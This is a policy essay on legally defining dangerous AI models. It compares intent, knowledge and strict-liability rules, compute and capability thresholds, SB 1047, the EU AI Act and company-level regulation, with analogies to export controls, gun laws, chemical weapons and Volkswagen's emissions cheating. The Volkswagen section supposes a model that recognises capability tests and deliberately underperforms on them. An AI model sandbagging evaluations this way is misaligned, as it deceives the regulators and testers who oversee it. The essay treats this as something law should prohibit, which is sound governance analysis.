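The American frontier laws don't cover this model, because it isn't general-purpose and its compute is one five-thousandth of their threshold. The Biden order's 10^23 threshold for biological models would not have covered it either, because the company used a fifth of that compute and chemical structures are not biological sequences.

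TsviBT's offences wouldn't apply either, since nobody is trying to build a general intelligence. A different intent rule could forbid developers from trying to design toxins, but it wouldn't cover a company that sincerely wants medicines. If "drug discovery" were a cover story, investigators could look at what the company rewarded the model for producing, whether anyone tested its molecules as treatments, and who the customers were.

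A knowledge standard probably covers the company from the start. Most chemists who build a model to avoid poisons would realise that someone could reverse it. The company could still argue that a reasonable developer would have expected the reversed model to suggest only well-known poisons, or molecules that nobody could make, so the law would have to specify how much help with toxins is too much.

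Under strict liability, the company is covered if the model can design toxins at the prohibited level, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. A university laboratory that trained the same model for teaching would be covered too.

The table shows how these rules apply to five developers, assuming the law clearly describes the prohibited ability and separates what a developer knew from what it should have expected.

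| Developer | Aimed at toxins | Actually knew | Should have expected | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants medicines and never considers misuse that a competent chemist would foresee | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wants medicines, finds the ability in testing and carries on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wants medicines and checks carefully, but users later find an ability nobody foresaw | No | No | No, until the discovery | Yes |
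| Secretly wants toxins and succeeds | Yes, if provable | Yes, if provable | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly wants toxins but builds a model that can't design them | Yes, if provable | No | No | No |

Only the intent rule covers the last developer, who may succeed on a later attempt. Strict liability is the only rule that covers the careful developer from the start. Requiring that developer to secure the model and restrict access to it would be reasonable, but imprisoning anyone who works there would be unjust.

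An epistemic element might cover the first model of this type because regulators would not have examined one before. Once they understood that it could design toxins, it would no longer be unfamiliar, and they would need one of the other rules to keep supervising it.

If the company publishes the model's parameters, a user can reverse the preference. That user clearly intends to design toxins, so an intent rule applies to the user but still not to the company, which by then can't recall the copies. A rule meant to prevent this has to apply to the company before it publishes the model, so it must rely on what the company should have expected or on what a test shows the model can do.

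## What happened when other fields defined dangerous things in these ways?

Laws in other fields have defined dangerous things by design features, test results and purpose for decades, so manufacturers and sellers have had time to respond. American export controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for a compute threshold. Rules on guns, diesel cars, chemical weapons and designer drugs show how the other kinds of definition have worked in practice.

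### Why stand-in terms fail

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, starts with the rule "no vehicles in the park," which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous. "Vehicle" stands in for some purpose, such as clean air or quiet. If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule needlessly keeps out electric cars. If it is to prevent loud music, the rule misses someone who carries in a loudspeaker. The article calls a rule misspecified when its stand-in term fails to serve the purpose behind it.

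Such terms can still be worth using. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an order to "drive safely".

Some rules fail because technology changes. In 1992 Congress put a royalty on equipment for making digital copies of music, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later held that the Rio, an early MP3 player, was exempt because it copied its music from a hard drive. As far as the article reports, nobody designed the Rio's storage to escape the law. By contrast, the Soviet Union deliberately exploited the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbade placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". It developed missiles that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit.

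A definition can also cover too much from the start. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars technically applied to ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

Writing a number into law can weaken its link to danger, because people begin to aim for it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* applies Goodhart's law here: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

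One remedy in the misspecification article is to state the rule's purpose in its text, so that courts can interpret unclear words in light of it. With a compute threshold, a stated purpose might help a court decide whether the compute used to train a larger model counts towards the total for a smaller model that learned from it, but it wouldn't let the court lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.

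### Supercomputers

From the early 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export powerful computers to many countries, because buyers could use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. The rule was based on each computer's speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limits below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress. Those from 1996 onward applied to civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China.

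| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years. Officials set it based on the computers on sale. The August 2000 limit was slightly above 26,000 MTOPS, the speed of machines they expected to be widely available early the next year. The 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 processors.

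Computers of a given speed remained militarily useful after shops began to sell them. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, noted that an earlier study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit of 28,000 MTOPS. The President's justification for that limit mentioned only 22.

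Buyers could also link ordinary machines into a cluster instead of buying a fast computer. By 1999 such clusters had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and the linking added only 10 to 30% to the cost of the machines. A research centre in India, one of the countries subject to the stricter limits, had built one such cluster. Some specialists told GAO that certain military problems couldn't be divided among many machines, so a limit on single computers might still have had some value.

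MTOPS was a poor measure even of single computers. GAO's *Export Controls* had explained in 1998 that it measured raw speed, not how well a machine ran a particular program. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

Government advisers considered counting processors instead, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. They also considered a standard benchmark called Linpack, but its scores would vary with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers would find ways round any benchmark. Other experts suggested a relative threshold based on a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. GAO found that nobody had fully assessed these ideas.

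By January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but a 1998 statute required him to keep them. The House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the statute's requirements in 2003, and MTOPS remained in use until 2006.

The replacement is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). It ignored the low-precision arithmetic that cheap consumer chips did well, and counted only high-precision arithmetic. It also gave a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which suited the most sensitive military work, and 0.3 to others. The new limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops", which different machines reached at different speeds:

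Vector machine: 0.75 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83 trillion operations per second

Other machine: 0.75 ÷ 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second

An AI law could likewise give extra weight to the training that teaches a model to reason, since a little of it can make a model much more capable. Someone would have to revise the weighting whenever methods changed. The new computer measure also needed updating, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised its limit.

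A threshold on total training compute avoids the worst weakness of MTOPS. Clusters defeated the export rule because it limited the speed of each machine, whereas a total of 10^26 operations is the same however many machines share them. But better training methods keep reducing the compute an ability needs, a problem that the export officials largely escaped. The misspecification article notes that between 2017 and 2021, better methods and cheaper computing together cut the cost of training a simple image classifier with 93% accuracy from $1,000 to $5. A danger that needs less compute calls for a lower threshold, but the July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow only increases, and the export officials only ever raised their limit.

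The United States responded more deliberately with its newer controls on AI chips. After the Commerce Department restricted exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold them there as the A800 and H800. The department restricted those too in October 2023, a year after the first controls. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around the limit again, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

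### Assault weapons

The 1994 federal assault weapons ban covered some guns by name and others by their features. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*, a semiautomatic rifle that took a detachable magazine was illegal if it had at least two of five features: a folding or telescoping stock, a protruding pistol grip, a bayonet mount, a flash suppressor (or a barrel threaded to take one) and a grenade launcher.

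Gun manufacturers removed enough features to comply with the federal assault weapons ban. Colt sold a version of its AR-15 rifle without the flash suppressor, threaded barrel or bayonet mount, but kept the pistol grip because the law allowed one listed feature. Intratec replaced its TEC-9 pistol with the AB-10, whose initials stood for "after ban". In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, a study for the Justice Department, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) found that the listed features had little to do with how the guns operated. An early draft of the law would have covered "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, but legislators narrowed this to exact copies to win votes.

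Production of AR-15-type rifles fell by 51% after the ban, then rose by 156% by 1999–2000. That put it about a quarter above its level in 1993–94, when manufacturers had rushed to build guns before the ban took effect. But production of assault pistols fell by 80% and then by another 35%, and one manufacturer, Intratec, went out of business. Pistol buyers seem to have cared more about the features the ban removed, although production of all handguns was falling at the time.

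The ban may have done some good. In six cities, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, mostly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. But assault weapons were used in only about 2% of gun crimes before the ban, and the use of other guns with large magazines offset the decline until at least the late 1990s.

The same law limited new magazines to ten rounds. This was a better choice of feature, because a manufacturer can't shrink a magazine without reducing the number of shots a person can fire before reloading. The limit still failed to reduce the use of large magazines, because the law exempted existing ones and Americans already had about 25 million. In 1998 the government stopped imports of rifles that could take large military magazines, after a study published by ATF, the federal firearms bureau, recommended adding that ability to the list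 of disqualifying features. The law expired in 2004.

Training compute is more like magazine size than a bayonet mount, because cutting it usually makes a model less capable unless the developer has a better method. Parameter count is closer to the bayonet mount, because a developer can often prune a model without weakening it. Like the exemption for existing magazines, a law that covers only new models will leave older ones in circulation, including open-weight models that people can copy without limit.

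Some American legislators now want to define guns by their internal mechanism. *The Gas-Operated Semi-Automatic Firearms Exclusion (GOSAFE) Act*, a fact sheet on one such bill from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, contrasts this with "cosmetic features that manufacturers can easily modify". But a definition based on mechanism can also be too narrow. Federal law defines a machine gun partly as one that fires more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a semiautomatic rifle fire very rapidly by using the recoil to work the trigger again for each shot. The government classed rifles with bump stocks as machine guns in 2018, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading in June 2024 (ATF 2026).

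### Diesel cars

Diesel emissions limits are a performance definition, because a car complies if it emits less than a set amount of pollution in a specified test. In the American test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the Environmental Protection Agency.

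The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, discovered the problem while trying to show that diesel cars built for America's strict limits were cleaner than those sold in Europe. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW had mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in a California government laboratory.

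California's regulators spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and offered a software update, but the cars still polluted too much when the regulators retested them. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to American criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of far larger settlements with owners. That year, Europe began requiring new types of car to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test.

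Besides requiring cars to pass an emissions test, American law prohibited "defeat devices", which reduce the effectiveness of emission controls in normal driving. Volkswagen therefore couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its cars had passed. An AI law with a capability threshold needs a similar rule against training a model to recognise a test and do badly on it. Such a rule wouldn't cover a model that learned to do this without anyone intending it.

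Road testing is harder to copy for AI models. The engineers needed only a car, a road and a way to measure the exhaust, and a car pollutes whenever someone drives it. A model's ability to break into networks may go unnoticed until someone uses it, and testers can't lawfully check for it by having the model attack a real company. Researchers can examine a downloaded open-weight model much as the engineers examined the Jetta, but for other models they need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

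### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", such as medicine, industry, research and protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the permitted purpose, so a country can't stockpile a warehouse full of nerve agent and say it is for research.

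The treaty has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to guide inspections. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Countries must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. A chemical can count as a weapon under the treaty without being on any of the lists.

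Chlorine isn't on any of the schedules, because water companies and manufacturers use enormous amounts of it. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty, concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in 2018. The definition clearly covered the attack but didn't prevent it. The treaty's members responded by suspending some of Syria's voting rights.

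The schedules also omitted Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. In March 2018 attackers used one against a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Using it as a weapon was already illegal, so the gap in the schedules affected only declarations and inspections. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not have covered the attack. Member countries agreed in November 2019 to add these agents to the schedules, and the change took effect in June 2020. The treaty's main achievement is that its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023.

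An AI treaty could use the same structure, with a ban based on purpose and a measurable threshold to direct inspections. But quantity would be much weaker evidence of purpose for models than for chemicals. A tonne of nerve agent is far more suspicious than a gram, but anyone with one copy of a dangerous model can make a thousand more in an afternoon. The amount of compute used to train a model may be better evidence. For example, inspectors might doubt that a model trained with 10^27 operations was meant only for customer service.

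The schedules also work because a chemical's structure determines most of what it does. Sarin, for example, is equally toxic in every laboratory. By contrast, a listed AI model could gain or lose a dangerous ability after brief fine-tuning, and new tools could change what it can do without changing its parameters.

### Designer drugs

American drug law originally listed banned substances one by one, so chemists could change a molecule slightly and sell a legal drug with much the same effect. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. Most courts have read it to cover a substance if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a seriously restricted drug and it either has a similar effect or the seller claims or intends that it does. The law treats such a substance as a banned drug "to the extent intended for human consumption".

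Sellers started calling their products bath salts, incense or plant food and printing "not for human consumption" on the packets, but the labels offered little protection. Stephen McFadden, who supplied "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia, used such labels but compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth in conversation, and a jury convicted him. Courts have generally treated a label as one piece of evidence, which jurors can reject if the price, the advertising or the seller's words suggest otherwise. In 2018 Congress wrote into law that a label can't by itself show that a substance wasn't intended for people to consume.

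McFadden did better on another point in 2015, when the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must prove the seller knew either that the law controlled the substance or what features made it an analogue. The Court sent the case back to the lower court because the jury instructions had not required enough knowledge.

Structural similarity has caused more trouble than the labels. Chemists have no agreed test for when two molecules are substantially similar, and in 1992 a federal judge in Colorado found the law too vague to apply to one drug after experts disagreed about whether it qualified. A verdict on one substance also doesn't settle the status of the next. The authorities have increasingly gone back to listing banned substances, sometimes by whole families. In 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned all fentanyl-related substances that fitted a structural description,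 and Congress made that ban permanent in 2025.

The treatment of labels is encouraging for an intent definition of dangerous AI, since a court wouldn't have to accept the name if a developer called its project a "generalist scientist tool". The Supreme Court's ruling is less encouraging, because it may be hard to convict a company whose managers avoid learning what a model can do.

Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) point out in *Defining “Frontier AI”* that the US Food and Drug Administration gives generic drugs a lighter review if they are similar enough to an approved drug, and they see a parallel with defining frontier AI by comparison with other models. For AI, the comparison would have to be between abilities, because models with the same architecture can differ greatly in what they can do, and models with different architectures can be almost equally dangerous.

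A law could also classify a model by whether it descends from another model. Investigators can often detect fine-tuning by comparing the two models' parameters, which a small modification leaves mostly unchanged. This comparison wouldn't work for distillation, because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's parameters.

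## How can the tests be combined and kept up to date?

An AI law can combine several tests, as the Chemical Weapons Convention and American emissions law do. It might use compute, performance and the size of the developer. How easily developers can evade the law depends largely on whether it applies when any one test is met or only when all of them are.

### One word in SB 1047

Adding a second test to a law's definition widens it if a model is covered by meeting either test, because a developer then has to stay below both to escape. It narrows the definition if a model must meet both tests to be covered, because the developer can then escape by staying below whichever is easier.

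Suppose a compute test misses 20% of dangerous models, a capability test misses 10%, and the two kinds of miss are unrelated. The combined law misses:

Joined with "or": 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%

Joined with "and": 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28%

The effect on harmless models is the reverse. If each test wrongly covers 10% of them, an "or" rule covers 19% and an "and" rule covers 1%. In practice, misses will be correlated, because a developer trying to evade one test will probably try to evade the other too, so 2% is optimistic.

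During 2024, California's SB 1047 switched from joining its tests with "or" to joining them with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes both versions. The May text covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. After critics said the bill would stifle innovation, the final text covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

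The table applies both texts to three models in a future year when 10^26 operations cost $30 million. All three perform at least as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Model | Operations | Cost | May text | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient newcomer | 3 × 10^25 | $9 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Large model, cheaply trained | 2 × 10^26 | $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
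| Larger model | 5 × 10^26 | $150 million | Covered | Covered |

The final text would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from January 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost test. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the newcomer would have passed the compute test but still not have been covered, because it cost only $9 million.

The cost test made no difference at first, because training with 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. But if $100 million buys 10^26 operations in one year, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, $100 million buys 8 × 10^26 operations six years later. The cost test would have worked like a second compute threshold that kept rising without anyone reviewing it.

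The May text also had a weakness, because it tied expected performance to the quantity of compute. The text would clearly have covered the newcomer if its efficiency came from well-known training methods. But if it had learned from a larger model's outputs, its developer could have argued that nobody would expect such performance from 3 × 10^25 operations. A clause about the model's expected performance, however the developer achieved it, would have avoided this argument.

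### How the EU classifies a model

The EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" class if the model meets any one of the Act's tests, though the developer can then object. Under Article 51 of the Act as adopted, one test is whether the model has high-impact capabilities, which regulators judge with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve.

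The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which puts the burden of proving otherwise on the provider. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore receive the notice before there is a model to evaluate.

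With the notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. In its guidelines, the Commission expects this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model remains classified as one with systemic risk.

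The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in the Act's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute or its estimated cost, the kinds of input and output the model handles, benchmark results, and the number of users. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class and keep it current.

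GPT-4 is above the threshold, but newer models have far surpassed it, so its provider would have a good argument for an exemption. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold but nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so the Commission could reasonably consider designating it.

A developer therefore can't be sure of escaping the European rules by stopping at 9 × 10^24 operations, whereas it could be sure of escaping the American state laws by stopping just below 10^26. But somebody has to find out that a model below the European threshold is highly capable, and a provider that tests it half-heartedly may never do so, or may not want to. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, and that providers don't have to disclose decisions such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy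 that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The Commission can now run its own evaluations, which would check a suspiciously weak result more directly.

### An unchanged threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers the AI Act gives it. The Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient.

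Governments have been asking for a change since at least January 2025, when France wanted a new threshold in place by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption.

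The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice made a similar complaint in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years. They suggested a new threshold, a fast way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capability, or a published promise to enforce the duties only against risks specific to the frontier.

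An internal Commission document from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But the Commission gave lower priority to work on the criteria for designating models (Bertuzzi, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). In April it still had not committed to a new figure. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a comparison of the American and European laws published after Illinois had passed its own, still gives the threshold as 10^25.

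Enforcement began without a revision. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than a month after its powers took effect, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set, sent to developers including some of the most advanced, covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Both sets concerned how companies carry out their duties, not which models belong in the systemic-risk class.

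The Commission seems to have its priorities in the wrong order. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably remove the presumption from models like GPT-5. That would do little harm if the Commission were ready to designate such models itself, because in Europe the threshold mainly shifts the burden of proof. Without clear criteria and staff to apply them, a higher threshold would in practice exempt many capable models.

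### Filter first, then test

Many researchers, including Koessler and colleagues, favour using compute as a filter and capability tests as the trigger for heavier duties. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) recommend the same pairing in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. They add that training compute still matters even when models use more inference compute. If two models use the same inference compute, the one with more training compute tends to do better.

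If duties depended on capability tests alone, developers would have a reason not to test. A compute threshold can make testing compulsory before anyone knows what the results will be.

The heavier duties, however, follow an "and" rule, because they apply only to models that both the filter and the tests flag. If the filter misses 20% of dangerous models and the tests miss 10% of the rest, 28% of dangerous models avoid these duties. Even with perfect tests, the 20% missed by the filter would go untested. These would include efficient general-purpose models such as Kimi K2.5, models distilled from larger ones, specialised biological models, and models that perform well only with heavy inference compute.

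The simplest remedy is a lower filter. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* implies about 44 new models above 10^25 a year in 2027 and 2028. If each takes one team 20 business days, the period the EU code considers enough for most tests, the work comes to:

44 × 20 = 880 team-days a year

Four teams working 220 days a year could do this testing. Repeating tests and building new ones would take more time, but the experts behind the EU code wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, which would be enough for both. A regulator of that size could probably also examine models trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations.

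Arnold and Bernardo suggest tiers of requirements, so that smaller developers might report on their models without having to run the same evaluations as larger ones. A law could ask for a short declaration and a few automated tests above 10^24 operations, and a full assessment above 10^25. A worrying result on the automated tests would also trigger the full assessment, even for a model below 10^25.

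Arnold and Bernardo also vary the treatment of copies and closely related models according to the duty involved. One report could cover several similar models, since repeating the paperwork achieves little. But a rule against a specific danger may have to cover distilled versions too, or developers will evade it by releasing those instead.

Regulators also need a way to exempt a model after it passes the filter. Arnold and Bernardo suggest that they could exempt one that has fallen out of use, or that has not materially contributed to a given risk after months of deployment. The second ground works better for dangers that leave visible evidence, such as fraud, than for rare catastrophes. A few months without an incident are weak evidence that a model could not help somebody build a biological weapon.

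### Regulating the company instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), proposes regulating the companies that spend the most on advanced AI, instead of using a definition of a dangerous model to trigger regulation. Its sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

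Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug manufacturers, because developers constantly change their models, combine them and use them to build others. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something the manufacturer does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so many of the rules apply to the bank as a whole.

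Their main example of a model-level loophole is o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly used too little compute for SB 1047 to cover it. With a company-level trigger, o1-mini's training compute wouldn't matter. OpenAI would have the same duties whether it trained one huge model, distilled it into ten small ones, or ran hundreds of small models together.

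A spending rule would also avoid many disputes about how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a compute total should include a failed training run that the developer restarts from a saved copy, or the compute used to run a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a much more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. A compute rule would have to specify whether the new model is also covered, whereas a spending rule would cover the company that made both.

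The duties can also cover problems that aren't properties of a particular model, such as a company losing control of a dangerous training method through poor security or failing to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have companies report regularly on new abilities in anything they are training, storing or running, and report major decisions between those regular reports. With this approach, nobody would have to decide whether an update was large enough to count as a new model.

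A company might try to avoid being covered by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already handle similar tactics in other areas, for example by treating banks under common control as one bank, or by disregarding a sham company and dealing directly with its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that only five to ten American firms are at the frontier, so an attempt by one of them would be easy to notice.

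Their definition of the research is less secure. It covers work on broadly capable models with the "express or foreseeable aim" of reasoning at least as well as a typical person. The word "foreseeable" prevents a company from avoiding the definition by renaming a project, but the company could still argue about how much of a shared computing bill or an engineer's salary counts as spending on that research. Such arguments matter far more for a company that spends $1.1 billion than for one that spends $10 billion.

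Spending on research is at least a better measure than the revenue tests in the state laws, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no products to sell. It would also exclude Airbnb, no matter how large an open model the company fine-tuned for customer service, unless Airbnb began spending a billion dollars a year on general-purpose AI.

The spending rule misses small developers with dangerous models. A start-up that distils a capable model for $5 million has spent 0.5% of the amount that triggers the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread well beyond the leading companies, and say they have no "very good answer" for how to regulate the rest. They recommend investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure, and argue that the leading companies would still need special supervision because new kinds of danger will probably appear there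 first.

Arnold and Bernardo prefer to combine compute thresholds with other measures, at least for now, because they think the special risks come from the models and not from the companies, which vary a great deal. The disagreement matters less if a law accepts either test. It could cover everything a billion-dollar developer does, as well as any model above a capability threshold, whoever made it. Regulators would still need a way to find a small developer's model, since spending records won't reveal it.

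### Who may change the number

Maldonado cites a projection that by 2030 there will be more than 200 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Many of them will be ordinary by then, while some dangerous models will fall below the threshold. Changing the threshold can't fully correct both errors, so whoever updates the definition also needs the power to add a capability test.

California's yearly review of its definitions produces only recommendations to the legislature. If the legislature acted on the first review during 2027, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2028. A year's delay matters because the compute needed to reach a given ability may be falling tenfold each year.

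A legislature can avoid some of this delay by writing a broad definition into the statute and letting an agency fill in the details. The statute has democratic authority and is harder to challenge in court, while the agency has more expertise and can act sooner. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a related argument about safety requirements. They recommend that regulators start with broad principles, supervise developers closely, and write more specific rules as they learn what works.

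Their argument depends partly on leading developers' ability to cope with uncertainty. That is reasonable for a company that knows the law covers it, but everyone else must also be able to tell from the definition that they are exempt. A small company near the threshold needs a clear answer more than a large one does. It therefore makes sense to keep the definition precise, revise it often, and leave more room for judgment in the duties.

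To revise a rule, a US federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that the steps before final publication take several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House office also reviews the costs and benefits, which typically adds several months.

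Suppose the whole process takes 18 months, and an agency wants to cover an ability that needs 10^26 operations when it starts. By the time the rule takes effect, the ability needs:

At a threefold reduction a year: 10^26 ÷ 3^1.5 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25

At a tenfold reduction a year: 10^26 ÷ 10^1.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10^24

The agency should therefore propose a threshold suited to the date when the rule will apply, not the date of the proposal. It could also schedule later reductions and cancel them if progress slowed. Comments are still useful because developers and outside researchers may know more than the agency about how fast methods are improving.

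Rulemaking can move faster in an emergency. An agency can skip some or all of the steps if it has "good cause", and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on chip exports to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule.

### What courts will let an agency do

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the US Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they give the agency's view weight only as far as it persuades them.

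A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. A federal law called for efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower wasn't small. The court upheld the department's reading because the law was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. Today the court would choose the reading it thought fit the statute best, and the manufacturers would have a better chance.

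"Frontier model" is at least as open to argument as "small electric motor". If Congress used the phrase without saying who may define it, a developer whose model was just above an agency's threshold could ask a court to rule that the model wasn't at the frontier. Even the prospect of such lawsuits might lead the agency to set the threshold cautiously high.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term. A statute worded like Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions and update them, would probably be upheld. But Congress has to anticipate what the agency will need, because permission to update a compute threshold may not include permission to replace it with a test of capability.

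Very broad permission creates a different risk, that a court will strike down the agency's rules. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a hypothetical agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years when somebody invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little compute. The agency adds a capability test, and a court strikes it down because Congress had said only that the agency could set "technical conditions".

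The older nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power entirely. It is a smaller obstacle at present, because a statute only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Some justices want a stricter standard.

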